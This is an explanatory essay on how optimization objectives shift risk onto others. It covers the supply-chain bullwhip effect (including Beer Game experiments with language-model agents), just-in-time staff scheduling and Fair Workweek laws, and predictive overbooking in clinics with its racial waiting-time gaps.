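Lee and colleagues begin with an idealized retailer whose orders exactly copy its sales. This is the best policy if the retailer has no reason to forecast from past demand, the supplier never runs short, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. They derive four causes of the bullwhip effect by dropping these conditions one at a time. In each case every firm behaves rationally, so telling managers to stay calm wouldn't be enough to fix the effect.

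Forecasting is one reason a retailer's orders vary more than its sales. When sales jump, the retailer replaces what it sold and orders extra because it now expects higher demand. In Lee and colleagues' model, part of each week's departure from average demand carries over to the next week. If half carries over, order variance is 1.75 times demand variance even when delivery is immediate. With a delivery time of two weeks, the ratio is about 2.6 because the retailer has to forecast further ahead.

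Shortages have a similar effect. If a manufacturer divides scarce goods in proportion to orders, each retailer has a reason to order more than it needs. General Motors avoids this by allocating scarce products to dealers according to their past sales.

Retailers also save on ordering and transport costs by placing large orders less often. For example, if ten shops each sell an average of 10 units a day, with a standard deviation of 3, their combined daily sales have a variance of 90. If each shop orders every five days and all ten order on the same day, the supplier's daily orders have a variance of 40,090. The variance falls to 4,090 if each shop picks its day at random, and to 90 if two shops order each day. The shops order as often as before and hold no more stock, so a delivery calendar removes the extra variance without shifting it to anyone else.

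The remaining cause is changing prices. When a manufacturer runs a promotion, retailers buy far more than they need and then order little until the next one. Disney and Lambrecht note that consumer demand for Campbell's chicken noodle soup was fairly stable, but demand at the factory was extremely variable because retailers stocked up in advance.

The supplier is sometimes responsible for the uncertainty it faces, because retailers are responding to promotions and rules for sharing out scarce goods that the supplier chose. Much of the variance in these examples is also added within the supply chain, so firms can remove it by changing a price or a calendar, whereas someone has to buffer real swings in customer demand.

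The effect compounds along a chain of firms. At a lighting manufacturer that Disney and Lambrecht studied, weekly sales in its smaller markets had an average coefficient of variation of 0.76. The coefficient was 1.20 for shipments one step up the chain and 2.21 a step above that. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), which presents supply chain simulation software, notes that the variance ratios multiply, so four firms that each triple the variance raise it 81-fold.

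### Ordering agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s about this problem. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and decide each week how much to order. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and goods take weeks to arrive. Researchers now run the game with language models and other learning programs as the players, so they can test whether agents that minimize only their own costs cause problems for the players upstream. Orders become more variable in these experiments, but it's less clear that the agents' objectives are the reason.

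In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), each agent's goal was to minimize its own stock and backlog costs. Customer demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8 and didn't depend on earlier weeks, so the agents had no trend to forecast. Order variance still rose along the chain, by 74% to 82% depending on the models. The models included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering.

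When demand is independent from period to period and ordering has no fixed cost, even a selfish retailer does best by ordering what it just sold, which adds no variance. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the variance the language models added. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that follows recent demand and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect, but they did find one with two kinds of agents trained by reinforcement learning. The language models seem to have added variance by ordering badly, which probably raised their own costs as well as their suppliers'.

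Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *AIM-Bench* that some of the models they tested avoided the usual human mistakes in the newsvendor problem but did poorly at preventing the bullwhip effect. So an agent can choose a single order well and still handle a chain of delayed deliveries badly.

Better information helps even when the objective stays the same. When Jiang and colleagues showed every agent the others' stock and backlogs, the average variance of orders fell for all four groups of models. For GPT-5, it fell from 31 to 14. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents told their neighbors how their orders would change if conditions changed. The chain's total cost was 42% lower than when agents shared only their orders and the reasoning behind them.

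The experiment that comes closest to testing local objectives is in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026). Even before any special training, a small language model, Qwen-3 4B, managed the chain at 77% lower cost than teams of students, but its orders were erratic. In repeated runs of the same game with customer demand fixed at 4 units a week, orders still differed from run to run, with larger differences further up the chain. Because demand was constant, there was no outside uncertainty to pass on, and the agents had created all of it.

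Long and colleagues then trained the model in two ways. When all four positions shared one model that learned from their combined experience, the average cost of a 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952. When each firm had its own model that learned only from that firm's costs, orders became slightly less variable, but some were still extreme, and the average cost was higher than with no training.

In the version of shared training that worked best, the reward for each decision was also based on the cost to the firm that made it. The successful agents differed mainly in sharing one model, which had to learn to order well from every position in the chain. The comparison therefore supports pooled learning, but it doesn't establish that own-cost objectives caused the failure or how much changing them would help.

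Experiments that changed the objective have had mixed results. In *Sharing is caring* (2026), a factory and a retailer trained by reinforcement learning performed worse overall when they shared a reward than when each had its own. The shared reward penalized each agent for the other's stockouts as well as its own, which isn't the same as minimizing their total cost. *Collaborating in a competitive world* (2025) reports that sharing rewards without sharing profits changed the agents' behavior only a little.

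A cleaner test would keep the model, information and training method the same and change only whose costs count. Until someone runs it, Disney and Lambrecht's calculation is the best evidence that a selfish retailer makes its supplier's work less steady. A limit on orders can help without retraining. When Long and colleagues capped the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand, the untrained model's average cost fell by 22% and its highest cost in 30 runs fell by 45%.

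## Staff scheduling software and hourly workers

A supplier with an unsteady customer can offer a discount for steadier orders. Hourly workers supply labor, but few have a contract that sets how much of it the employer must buy or how late the employer can change the schedule. According to survey data cited in *Predictably Unstable?* (2026), 54% of hourly workers in a cohort of Americans born in the early 1980s got less than two weeks' notice of their schedules. The average worker's hours fluctuated by 37% from week to week.

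### From forecast to shift

In just-in-time scheduling, an employer decides who works as close as possible to the moment it needs the labor. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how retail chains do this. The finance department forecasts a store's sales or customer traffic by taking the figure from the same week of the previous year and adjusting it for business trends and the weather. A formula then converts the forecast into a budget of labor hours. Scheduling software assigns hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among part-timers, based on when they have said they can work. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the store needs, so the software spreads a small number of hours over many people.

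The store's manager edits and posts this schedule, but can still change it afterward by cancelling or shortening a shift or asking someone to stay late. Some employers also use on-call shifts, where a worker keeps the time free and learns only a few hours ahead whether to come in. The later the employer decides, the more it knows about demand, which reduces the mismatch cost from the newsvendor calculation.

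The objective behind such a schedule includes payroll hours and, at best, sales lost to understaffing. It leaves out the cost of a babysitter hired for a cancelled shift, the income from a second job turned down to stay available, and lost sleep. *Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) reports that, in a survey of over 16,000 service workers, those with unstable schedules slept worse, although a survey like this can't establish that the schedules were the cause.

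Some of the uncounted costs fall on the employer, so they aren't externalities. Williams and colleagues studied the clothing chain Gap, where 49% of part-time staff had a second job and therefore often couldn't come in when a store needed them. At one large store, simpler schedules cut the time managers spent preparing each one from three days to four hours. A company that included these costs in its calculation would make more money, whereas including what workers pay for babysitters would only make its costs look higher.

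Store managers also had their own reasons to cut hours. When a Gap store went over its hours budget, an email went out to the whole district with that store highlighted in red. A manager under this pressure may send people home whatever the software recommends.

*Compensation for Unstable and Unpredictable Work Schedules* (Fugiel, 2022) compares an unstable schedule to a call option, which gives the buyer the right, but not the obligation, to purchase something later at a set price. The seller charges a premium, which is higher if prices are volatile or the option lasts longer. An employer with an unstable schedule holds a similar option on a worker's time. If the worker gets no premium, the option is free, and the employer has no reason to use it sparingly.

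### Evidence from small businesses

Farkas's records of restaurants and shops come from Homebase, a company whose software small businesses use to post shifts, track attendance and run payroll. The records run from 2016 to 2022, and the businesses typically had 5 to 50 staff.

On an average workday, the hours a person worked differed from the previous day's schedule by about 1.3 hours, and most of the differences were cuts. Restaurants scheduled people for an average of 25.5 hours a week, but people worked only 23.1. These businesses seem to put a buffer of extra hours on the schedule and pay only for the part they use, though some of the gap must come from workers who called in sick or left early.

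Businesses control some of the causes of slow days, so Farkas used the weather, which managers can't control. Farkas compared days in the same county, month and industry, accounting for differences between workers. The baseline was a dry day with a temperature between 60 and 70°F.

Rain widened the gap between scheduled and worked hours by 4% to 38%, depending on how much fell. Days below 30°F widened it by 10–15%, but days between 90 and 100°F by only 1.3%. Since the base gap was 1.3 hours, this added about a minute on a hot day, around ten minutes on a freezing one and up to half an hour on the wettest days. These are averages, so a few people may have lost most of a shift while their coworkers lost nothing.

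Farkas checked whether bad weather was simply keeping staff at home, which should affect every business in roughly the same way. But the gap grew less at the tenth of businesses with the steadiest weekly hours, where staffing probably depends less on how many customers come in. This suggests that employers made at least some of the changes.

Farkas also followed about 14,000 workers who moved between businesses in the data. Those who left an unpredictable business for a predictable one soon had more predictable hours, and those who moved the other way soon had less predictable hours. Differences between employers explained somewhat more of the variation in predictability than differences between workers did.

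To test whether workers could learn to predict the changes, Farkas trained a program to predict the next day's scheduled hours from the previous two weeks of schedules, hours worked, weather and other information. Its typical error was 1.84 hours, more than a quarter of an average shift.

### When the minimum wage goes up

Farkas also studied eight states that raised their minimum wage by more than a dollar at once, comparing them with states that had no such increase or hadn't had one yet. Average pay rose by only about 30 cents an hour, because many workers already earned more than the old minimum. Weekly hours didn't fall by a statistically significant amount.

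Workers' hours became much less steady. The standard deviation of a worker's weekly hours, measured over four weeks, roughly doubled, rising by nearly 4 hours. The gap between scheduled and worked hours grew by five or six minutes a day. Very hot or cold days also had a larger effect after the increase, adding a further 8 to 17 minutes to the gap.

Higher wages give employers more reason to send workers home when there is little to do, because each idle hour costs more. Farkas's model, in which employers have to compensate workers for changes to their shifts, suggests another reason higher wages may lead to more of these changes. If the law sets the wage above the level needed to keep workers, they will put up with more changes before they quit, so the employer can make those changes without paying extra.

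Most of the added variation probably came from the posted schedules, which gave people more hours in some weeks and fewer in others. Last-minute cuts can't explain most of it, because six minutes a day comes to about 20 minutes over a typical week, far less than 4 hours.

To estimate what this cost workers, Farkas valued an hour of their time at 33% to 75% of their average wage of $9.87. At those rates, the additional last-minute changes cost each worker about $1 to $2 a week. Valued the same way, the 4 hours of added week-to-week variation cost $13 to $30 a week, more than the roughly $10 a week that the raise added to their pay.

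The higher estimate treats an hour of standard deviation as an hour of lost time, which is a strong assumption. Someone who alternates between 20-hour and 28-hour weeks hasn't lost 4 hours a week, and may be able to use the free time if they know about it early enough. But a short week just before the rent is due could hurt them much more than this method captures. Both estimates also cover only the increase in unpredictability after the minimum wage rose, not the unpredictability that already existed.

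Farkas's results show that small businesses pass the risk of slow days on to their staff, but they don't isolate the software's effect. Every business in the data used Homebase, so there is no comparison group without it. Managers also create and assign the shifts themselves, and they might have made the same cuts with a paper schedule.

### The Gap experiment

At Gap, software produced the schedules and managers then edited them. By the time the main experiment began in November 2015, the company had ended on-call shifts and required two weeks' notice of schedules at all its US stores. The experiment tested the effects of going further at some stores.

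The experiment included 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas and ran until August 2016. Nineteen stores changed how they scheduled staff and nine served as a control group. All were assigned at random except three that had taken part in a pilot. Managers in the 19 stores tried to standardize shift start and end times and to give people the same shifts each week. They offered some part-timers an informal guarantee of at least 20 hours, and staff could use an app to swap shifts. Thirteen of the stores also received some additional staffing.

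Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) report in *Doing Well by Doing Good* that sales rose by 3.3%, hours of labor fell by 1.8%, and sales per hour of labor rose by 5.1%. In an earlier report, Williams and colleagues had estimated the rise in sales at 7%. The stores made several changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Schedules became only modestly steadier. Start or end times moved by at least 15 minutes in 41% of shifts under the new practices, compared with 46% otherwise. By the last quarter of the experiment, the standard deviation of scheduled weekly hours was nearly 7 in the control stores and just under 6 in the stores using the new practices.

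If such small changes can raise sales, Gap's earlier scheduling had probably been hurting its own business. Managers said people with regular shifts knew the stock better and arrived on time more often. Experienced staff became less likely to leave, although overall turnover didn't change.

When the new practices were at their peak, part-timers in the treatment stores worked about an hour and a half less per week than those in the control stores. About half of part-timers in both groups wanted more hours. The experiment made hours steadier, but it may have slightly lowered some workers' average earnings.

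### Customers, head office and the software

Changes in customer traffic, which retailers often blame for unstable schedules, explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours at Gap. An earlier study of another retailer had found the same percentage.

Managers attributed much of the rest to decisions at head office. One expected a shipment of 250 boxes and received 11. Another said a promotion had changed the store's window display three times in a week. Visits by company leaders were also disruptive. One manager had to add 100 to 150 hours of work with four days' notice, and another used 70 hours to prepare for a visit that never took place.

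Staff calling in sick also contributed to the other 70%, so head office doesn't account for all of it. The interviews show what managers noticed but don't measure how much each cause contributed. Still, late changes to promotions are variance that Gap creates and passes on, and it could remove some of that variance by deciding on promotions earlier.

How a store divides up its hours can also create variance. Suppose a store needs 300 hours of work every week and has 20 part-timers. It could give each person 15 hours every week, or it could give half of them 20 hours and the other half 10, then switch the groups every week. The store's total hours are steady in both cases, but in the second, each person's weekly hours have a standard deviation of 5 hours.

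Software that checks only the hours budget and people's availability would rate these two schedules equally. Something like this seems to have happened at Gap, where Williams and colleagues plotted the scheduled hours of 21 part-timers at one store. Individual hours swung widely while the average stayed fairly steady. Managers complained that the software made it hard to reuse the previous week's schedule, and in the experiment they often had to override the software to give people regular shifts.

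The design of the software matters most clearly when two schedules cost the same. A program that then chose the one closer to last week's would make workers' hours steadier without adding to the payroll.

### How far self-interest goes

Employers may not stabilize schedules enough even once they understand their own costs, though the Gap results might suggest that they would. *Call to Duty*, the study of servers' schedules at a restaurant chain, shows why. One of its researchers summarizes the results in Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws*.

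The researchers compared servers' sales on regular shifts with their sales when managers had added or extended shifts at short notice. When a manager asked a server to stay later that same day, the average check was 4.4% smaller than on a regular shift, because the server did less to sell extra or more expensive items. But when servers got about two days' notice of an additional shift, their checks were no smaller on average. These shifts lasted about 6 hours, compared with 2.5 for the same-day extensions, so the additional pay may have made up for the inconvenience.

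Including this loss of sales in a scheduling model raised expected profit by up to 1%, which is substantial for restaurants with net margins of 3–5%. A restaurant using such a model would make fewer same-day extensions but would still have little reason to give more than a few days' notice.

The researchers also found that cancelling part of a server's schedule had no immediate effect on sales by that server or by coworkers. Volatile schedules may lead people to quit later, but better accounting of the restaurant's own sales would do little to protect workers from cancellations, which take away income they were expecting.

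### Putting a price on late changes

Fair Workweek laws try to make employers pay some of these costs. San Francisco introduced the first in 2015, and eight other local governments and the state of Oregon have followed. Most of the laws require 14 days' notice of schedules. An employer who changes a schedule with less notice must pay the worker extra, called predictability pay. Schneider and Harknett (2026) review the evidence on these laws in *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?*

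Seattle law requires an employer to pay a worker an extra hour's wages for changing the time of a shift, and half of the lost wages for cancelling or shortening one. Suppose a shop pays $20 an hour and is considering sending someone home four hours early. Without the law, this saves $80, so the shop will do it whenever the four hours of work are worth less than $80. With the law, the shop owes the worker $40, so it saves only $40 and will send the worker home only when the work is worth less than that. A worker who is sent home then loses $40 instead of $80.

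A scheduling program can account for this fee without data on a worker's childcare or sleep, because its designer only has to include the fee as another cost. Half of the lost wages may not be the right amount, though, since the fee is the same for a student who is glad to leave early and a parent who has already paid a babysitter.

The laws have improved advance notice. The share of workers with at least two weeks' notice rose by 11 percentage points in a study of Seattle and by 18 points in a study of retail workers in Los Angeles. A study of the laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Philadelphia and Chicago together found a rise of 13 points, and a fall of 7 points in the share of workers who had a shift's timing changed in the past month.

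The same five-law study found no statistically significant effect on cancelled shifts. The separate studies of Seattle and Los Angeles found drops of 7 and 17 percentage points, but the Los Angeles estimates are imprecise. The surveys recorded only whether a worker had a shift cancelled in the past month, so they would not detect a fall from three cancellations to one.

Weak compliance could be part of the explanation. Almost half of covered workers in Seattle still reported less than two weeks' notice. A survey in Seattle, New York City and Chicago found that covered workers received compensation for cancelled or shortened shifts about as often as uncovered workers nearby. If employers don't expect to pay the fee, it won't affect their decisions.

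Predictability pay also does nothing to stop schedules from changing every week, as long as they are posted two weeks ahead. A study of three large retailers in Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia found that notice improved, but the days and times people worked were no more consistent than before. This matters because most of the added variation that Farkas found after minimum wage increases probably came from posted schedules. Farkas also notes that many of these laws exclude small businesses like the ones in the Homebase data.

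Employers can avoid the fee for cutting a shift by scheduling fewer hours from the start, and critics warn that this will reduce workers' pay. The evidence is mixed. One study of four laws found that part-time work rose by 9 percentage points compared with full-time work, mostly among people who wanted more hours, but the study couldn't identify precisely which workers the laws covered. The five-law study found no significant change in usual weekly hours. In Emeryville, California, workers had fewer but longer workdays, with no significant change in total hours.

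A study of Oregon found no overall effect on employment or hours, but in some of its models men's employment and hours rose slightly while women's fell, a shift that an average across all workers would hide. Schneider and Harknett mention two possible explanations: managers may believe that men are easier to schedule under the new rules, or men may be more willing to accept schedule changes that break those rules.

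Fewer studies have examined whether the laws improve people's lives, but the early results are encouraging. In Seattle, the share of workers reporting good sleep rose by 11 percentage points, and the share experiencing material hardship fell by 10. The Emeryville study also found that parents had less trouble sleeping.

### Whether workers get something in return

Opponents of these laws argue that workers already receive something for the risk. It could be higher pay, which economists call a compensating differential when it makes up for a drawback of the job, as night-shift premiums do. Workers might also accept variable hours because they like the flexibility.

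Employers might have to pay workers a large premium to accept schedules the employer sets. Fugiel describes an experiment by Mas and Pallais, who offered applicants for call center jobs different combinations of pay and schedules. On average, the applicants would give up 20% of their wages to work a standard workweek instead of a schedule set by the employer.

Fugiel looked for such a premium in a national survey that followed Americans born between 1980 and 1984. The study covered 6,368 employees interviewed between 2011 and 2018, and compared each person's pay under different kinds of schedules. This rules out the possibility that people with unstable schedules earn less simply because they have less education or ability.

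The table compares four schedules with a stable schedule, in which workers have substantial control over their hours, those hours vary little, and workers get more than a week's notice. The employer controls the hours in the other four.

| Schedule | Hourly pay | Likes the job very much | Has a flexible schedule as a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid: steady hours, more than a week's notice | −2.9% | −13.0 points | −16.3 points |
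| Unstable: hours vary by at least 25%, more than a week's notice | −2.9% | −10.7 points | −13.1 points |
| Unpredictable: steady hours, a week's notice or less | −5.4% | −15.9 points | −17.1 points |
| Erratic: hours vary by at least 25%, a week's notice or less | −5.5% | −18.3 points | −7.8 points |

None of these schedules came with higher pay. The pay penalties for unpredictable and erratic schedules are statistically significant in the model used for the table. They weaken when Fugiel controls for more features of the job, such as medical benefits and paid leave, but don't become premiums. People with erratic schedules were also about 12 percentage points less likely to be with the same employer two years later, so they don't seem to be trading unstable hours now for a secure job later.

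The figures for job satisfaction are harder to interpret. People with rigid schedules had steady hours and reasonable notice, but they were much less satisfied than people with stable schedules and no more satisfied than people with unstable ones. Much of the dissatisfaction therefore seems to come from a lack of control over working hours, whether or not the hours vary.

The argument about flexibility also has some support. Among people whose employers controlled their hours, those with erratic schedules were more likely than those with rigid schedules to report flexibility as a benefit, but they were less satisfied and no better paid.

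Fugiel's method can't rule out every other explanation, because people don't change jobs at random. Someone who loses a good job may have to take one with both lower pay and worse hours. Survey errors also kept some people from answering the scheduling questions. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that employers generally pay for the option they hold on workers' time.

Research on ride-hailing gives the best evidence that variable hours can be valuable. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) used Uber drivers' hourly earnings and driving times to estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept at different times. A driver's surplus is what they earn above that amount. They found that drivers gained more than twice as much surplus as they would under less flexible arrangements, and that drivers would cut their hours by more than two thirds if they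 had to work inflexible hours at the same pay. Chen and colleagues disclose that Uber supplied the data and had the right to check how the paper presented confidential information.

These drivers can decide for themselves to stop working when a child gets sick, whereas a shop worker with an erratic schedule has to wait for the manager's decision. Both may have hours that vary by the same amount, so an auditor who measures only the variance can't tell whether the variation helps or harms the worker.

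Choosing when to work can be valuable to drivers, but they still bear the risk of swings in demand. *Workers' Health under Algorithmic Management*, a 2023 review, points out that platform workers generally earn nothing while they wait for the next job.

Gap's app gave shop workers some of the same control by letting them give away shifts they didn't want and pick up others. About 62% of part-timers with access to the app used it for this. Coworkers took 72% of the shifts posted at least a week ahead, but only 30% of those posted less than a day ahead.

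## Clinics that overbook the patients likeliest to miss appointments

The objective used to schedule a shop's staff leaves out most of the burden a changed shift puts on an employee. Programs that book medical appointments usually count patients' time, but they can still make some patients wait much longer than others.

Outpatient clinics have an average no-show rate of about 23%, according to a review of 105 studies cited in *Stochastic Appointment Scheduling with Patient-and-Time-Dependent Probability Distributions* (Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi, 2026). Clinics pay for the doctor's time even when a slot is empty, so many overbook, giving two patients the same time in the hope that one stays away. If both come, one waits, and the doctor may finish late.

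Clinic scheduling optimizers usually minimize a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. Predictive overbooking adds a machine learning model that estimates each patient's probability of showing up, and the optimizer uses those estimates to decide who gets which slot.

### Why the least reliable patients share a slot

Suppose a clinic has two half-hour slots left in the day and three patients to schedule. Ana shows up with probability 0.9, and Ben and Cal each with probability 0.6. Patients show up independently of one another, nobody is late, and every visit takes 30 minutes. Two patients share the last slot. If both come, one waits 30 minutes and the doctor works 30 minutes of overtime.

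| | Ben and Cal share | Ana and Ben share |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both come | 36% | 54% |
| Expected waiting, all patients together | 10.8 min | 16.2 min |
| Expected overtime | 10.8 min | 16.2 min |
| Expected idle time | 7.8 min | 13.2 min |

The chance that both patients come is the product of their probabilities, so it is lowest for the two least reliable people. Idle time is lower too, because Ana nearly always fills a slot by herself, while Ben and Cal cover for each other. Since every cost is lower when Ben and Cal share, the optimizer prefers that schedule whatever the weights are. (If the shared slot comes first instead, idle time and overtime no longer depend on who shares it, but total waiting is still lower with Ben and Cal, at 20.5 minutes against 25.9.)

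Ana never waits, because the shared slot is last. When Ben comes, there is a 60% chance that Cal comes too. If the doctor is equally likely to take either of them first, Ben has a 30% chance of waiting half an hour. His wait has a mean of 9 minutes and a standard deviation of nearly 14 minutes. Overbooking has raised both the mean and the variance of his wait, so this isn't a pure variance transfer.

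*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger example with five patients and four slots. Two of the three least reliable patients share a slot, and the third has the next slot. If the third doesn't come, the doctor can catch up before anyone else arrives. One of the two reliable patients never waits, and the other waits only if all three unreliable patients come.

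### Counting patients only in a total

The objective includes Ben and Cal's waiting, which gives them some protection. If the clinic could open a third slot and see all three patients separately, nobody would wait, but the doctor would be idle for 27 minutes on average. If the objective left out waiting, the clinic would overbook, because idle time and overtime together come to only 18.6 minutes when Ben and Cal share a slot. If a patient's minute counted as much as a doctor's, including waiting would bring the shared slot's total to 29.4 minutes, and the clinic would open the third slot. The clinic would switch when a patient's minute counts for about 0.78 of a doctor's.

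But the objective counts only total waiting time. Half an hour of waiting for Ben counts the same as three minutes for each of ten patients, whether or not Ben also waited last time. Giving waiting a higher weight makes the clinic overbook less often, but it doesn't change who waits when the clinic does overbook, because booking Ben and Cal together still adds the least to the objective.

A sum of waiting times also gives everyone's minutes equal weight. Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* describes an hourly worker who skips an appointment because they need the pay for rent. The clinic then double-books this patient's next visit, and two unpaid hours off work become three. The extra hour probably hurts this patient more than it would hurt someone on a salary, but it adds the same 60 minutes to the total.

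### The gap between Black patients and others

Overbooking patients by their predicted no-show risk tends to make groups with a higher predicted risk wait longer. *Predictors of No-Show in Neurology Clinics*, which covers about 71,000 appointments, reports that Black patients' odds of missing an appointment were 1.47 times those of white patients. People miss appointments for reasons such as a lack of transport or childcare, or a job they can't leave.

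In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of predictive overbooking at a large US specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, and the clinic was on the East Coast, according to Jercich's *Study*, a news report on the paper. About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% were Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023).

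The prediction model estimated each patient's probability of showing up. It could use the day of the week, the patient's past no-shows, and socioeconomic details such as zip code, marital status and employment. When an optimizer used these estimates to minimize the standard weighted sum, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients.

Samorani and colleagues calculated these waits from real attendance records, using the schedules that the standard method would produce. Healthcare Brew writes as though the clinic used the algorithm, but the paper's abstract presents the clinic only as the motivation for the study.

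The researchers tried several ways to close the gap, and Shanklin and colleagues compare the results. A good schedule here is one with a low weighted sum of waiting, idle time and overtime.

| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | none | 14% |
| Predictions without socioeconomic features | 10% | 4% |
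| Minimize the wait of the individuals likely to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the racial group likely to wait longest | not statistically significant | 1% |

Removing the socioeconomic features still left a racial gap in waiting times because a patient's history of no-shows also correlates with race. The most successful method kept all the predictions and changed the objective. This race-aware objective replaces everyone's waiting time with that of whichever racial group has the longest expected wait, and counts idle time and overtime as before. The optimizer therefore lowers its cost by cutting that group's wait until the other group's is longer.

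Evening out the waits adds little to the total cost, probably because the two groups' show-up probabilities overlap. Suppose two Black patients show up with probabilities 0.60 and 0.61, two white patients with 0.62 and 0.63, and the clinic has three slots, the last of which two patients share. Minimizing the standard objective puts both Black patients in the shared slot, so they wait an average of 5.5 minutes each and the white patients never wait. If the patients with probabilities 0.61 and 0.62 trade places, both groups wait an average of 2.8 minutes, and the total cost (with equal weights) rises by only about 1%.

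Equalizing waits would raise the total cost far more if the groups' attendance rates differed sharply. If both Black patients came half the time and both white patients came 90% of the time, making one of each share the slot would raise it by more than 60%. The 1% loss comes from one clinic's patients, and other clinics would need to run the calculation for theirs.

### Objections to using race

One worry is that the race-aware objective penalizes patients who reliably turn up. In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), Harris responds by calling the method "a rare win-win-win situation". That claim is too strong, because a method that barely changes the total cost can't shorten one group's wait so much without lengthening someone else's. Santa Clara Magazine acknowledges that white patients would have to share the waiting.

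The researchers' moral reply is more convincing. In a passage that Jercich quotes, they trace Black patients' missed appointments to socioeconomic obstacles rooted in racial discrimination. In their view, giving these patients worse slots would penalize them for that discrimination.

This argument supports fairness between groups but doesn't settle who should wait within each group. The race-aware objective still lets the optimizer assign the least reliable patients of each race to the shared slots. A white patient who misses appointments because he has no car gets no protection from this objective and may wait longer than before.

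Shanklin and colleagues also consider whether a clinic may lawfully use race this way. They write that US rules restrict the use of such data in housing, lending and hiring but not in healthcare. They add that the Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidelines advise against using it for critical tasks such as diagnosis, and that scheduling may not count as critical. They don't conclude that the practice is always legal, because the law varies by place and use.

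Shanklin and colleagues argue that trying to make the software colorblind helps preserve existing racism. In their comparison of methods, removing the socioeconomic features still left a 10% gap, and the objective that avoided race left an 8% gap. A clinic that rejects race-aware scheduling therefore has to accept some disparity or find a different approach.

### Helping patients attend

A clinic can also use the predictions to help patients get to their appointments. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a no-show predictor from Epic, a maker of electronic health record software. The model's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. They rebuilt the model without personal characteristics, but past no-shows could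 still reflect problems such as not being able to take time off work. The researchers decided to use the predictions only for measures that benefit patients.

In the 12 clinics that adopted this approach, no-show rates fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. There was no control group, so other changes could explain some of the drop. If the 9% is a relative fall, a clinic with a no-show rate of 23% would still have one of about 21%, and would still have a reason to overbook.

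The kind of help matters. *Nudging New York*, a study of 53,149 visits to community health centers in 2017 and 2018, found that a reminder had little effect on no-shows overall. The strongest predictor of attendance was whether the patient had an assigned provider, followed by how far ahead the appointment was booked. Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi calculate that personalized reminders could cut scheduling costs by 23%, but only if patients respond to them and tell the clinic when they can't come.

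Attendance and scheduling may also affect each other. An earlier version of the overbooking study, Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, suggests in its abstract, without measuring the effect, that long waits may discourage patients and lead to more no-shows. If so, the model would predict a higher risk for those patients, and the optimizer would give them more shared slots. *Longer Appointment Duration Reduces Future Missed Appointments in Safety-Net Clinics (2025)* gives indirect support, since patients at a Texas clinic network who had longer appointments were less likely to miss later ones. That association could have other causes. For example, sicker patients may both need more time and be keener to return.

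### Newer ways to schedule

One alternative needs no data on race and guarantees every patient a maximum wait, even in the worst case. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (Bauerhenne, Kolisch and Schulz, 2024) minimizes the cost of idle time and overtime within that limit. Its optimizer uses the total number of no-shows but no individual predictions, so it can't give patients worse slots because of a high predicted risk.

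Suppose the first visit of the day could take up to 30 minutes and the limit on waiting is 10. The second appointment must then be at least 20 minutes after the first, which rules out the half-hour wait that Ben risked. In tests with data from a hospital radiology department, the waits, again calculated rather than observed, were limited and more evenly spread than under a weighted sum.

Limiting waits has a drawback, because waiting below the limit no longer counts in the objective. Bauerhenne and colleagues prove that for a fixed order of patients, if the penalty for idle time doesn't rise as the day goes on, the best schedule books everyone as early as the limits allow. Patients may therefore wait right up to the limit even when a little idle time would have spared them. Clinics could avoid this by keeping waiting in the objective as well as limiting it.

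Other recent work makes more use of individual predictions. Amalina and An (2026), in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program in a simulation based on appointment records from a healthcare provider in the Middle East. For each request, the program books the patient alone, books two people into one slot or turns the request down. Part of its reward is highest when the expected number of people in a slot is one. The program gets a full score on that part for pairing two patients who each have a 50% chance of coming, but 0.2 for pairing two who each have a 90% chance.

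The program is also rewarded when only one of two double-booked patients comes, which discourages crowding. But the simulation ends at the appointment time and doesn't model how long anyone waits, so waiting affects the reward only indirectly, through crowding. The reward still favors double-booking people who often miss appointments over people who nearly always come.

Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi's method keeps the standard weighted sum. They calculate that accounting for how each patient's no-show risk varies with appointment time cuts total cost by 67% on average, which gives clinics a strong reason to use such predictions. They found optimal solutions for several cases with up to 14 patients, but the savings haven't yet been shown in a working clinic.

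Evidence from real clinics is harder to tie to an algorithm. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* analyzed no-shows and long waits across about 74,000 appointments at a children's hospital in Toronto. It found inequities linked to low income and language barriers but didn't test how much of the waiting came from the way the hospital assigned slots.

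## Cruise control and the cars behind

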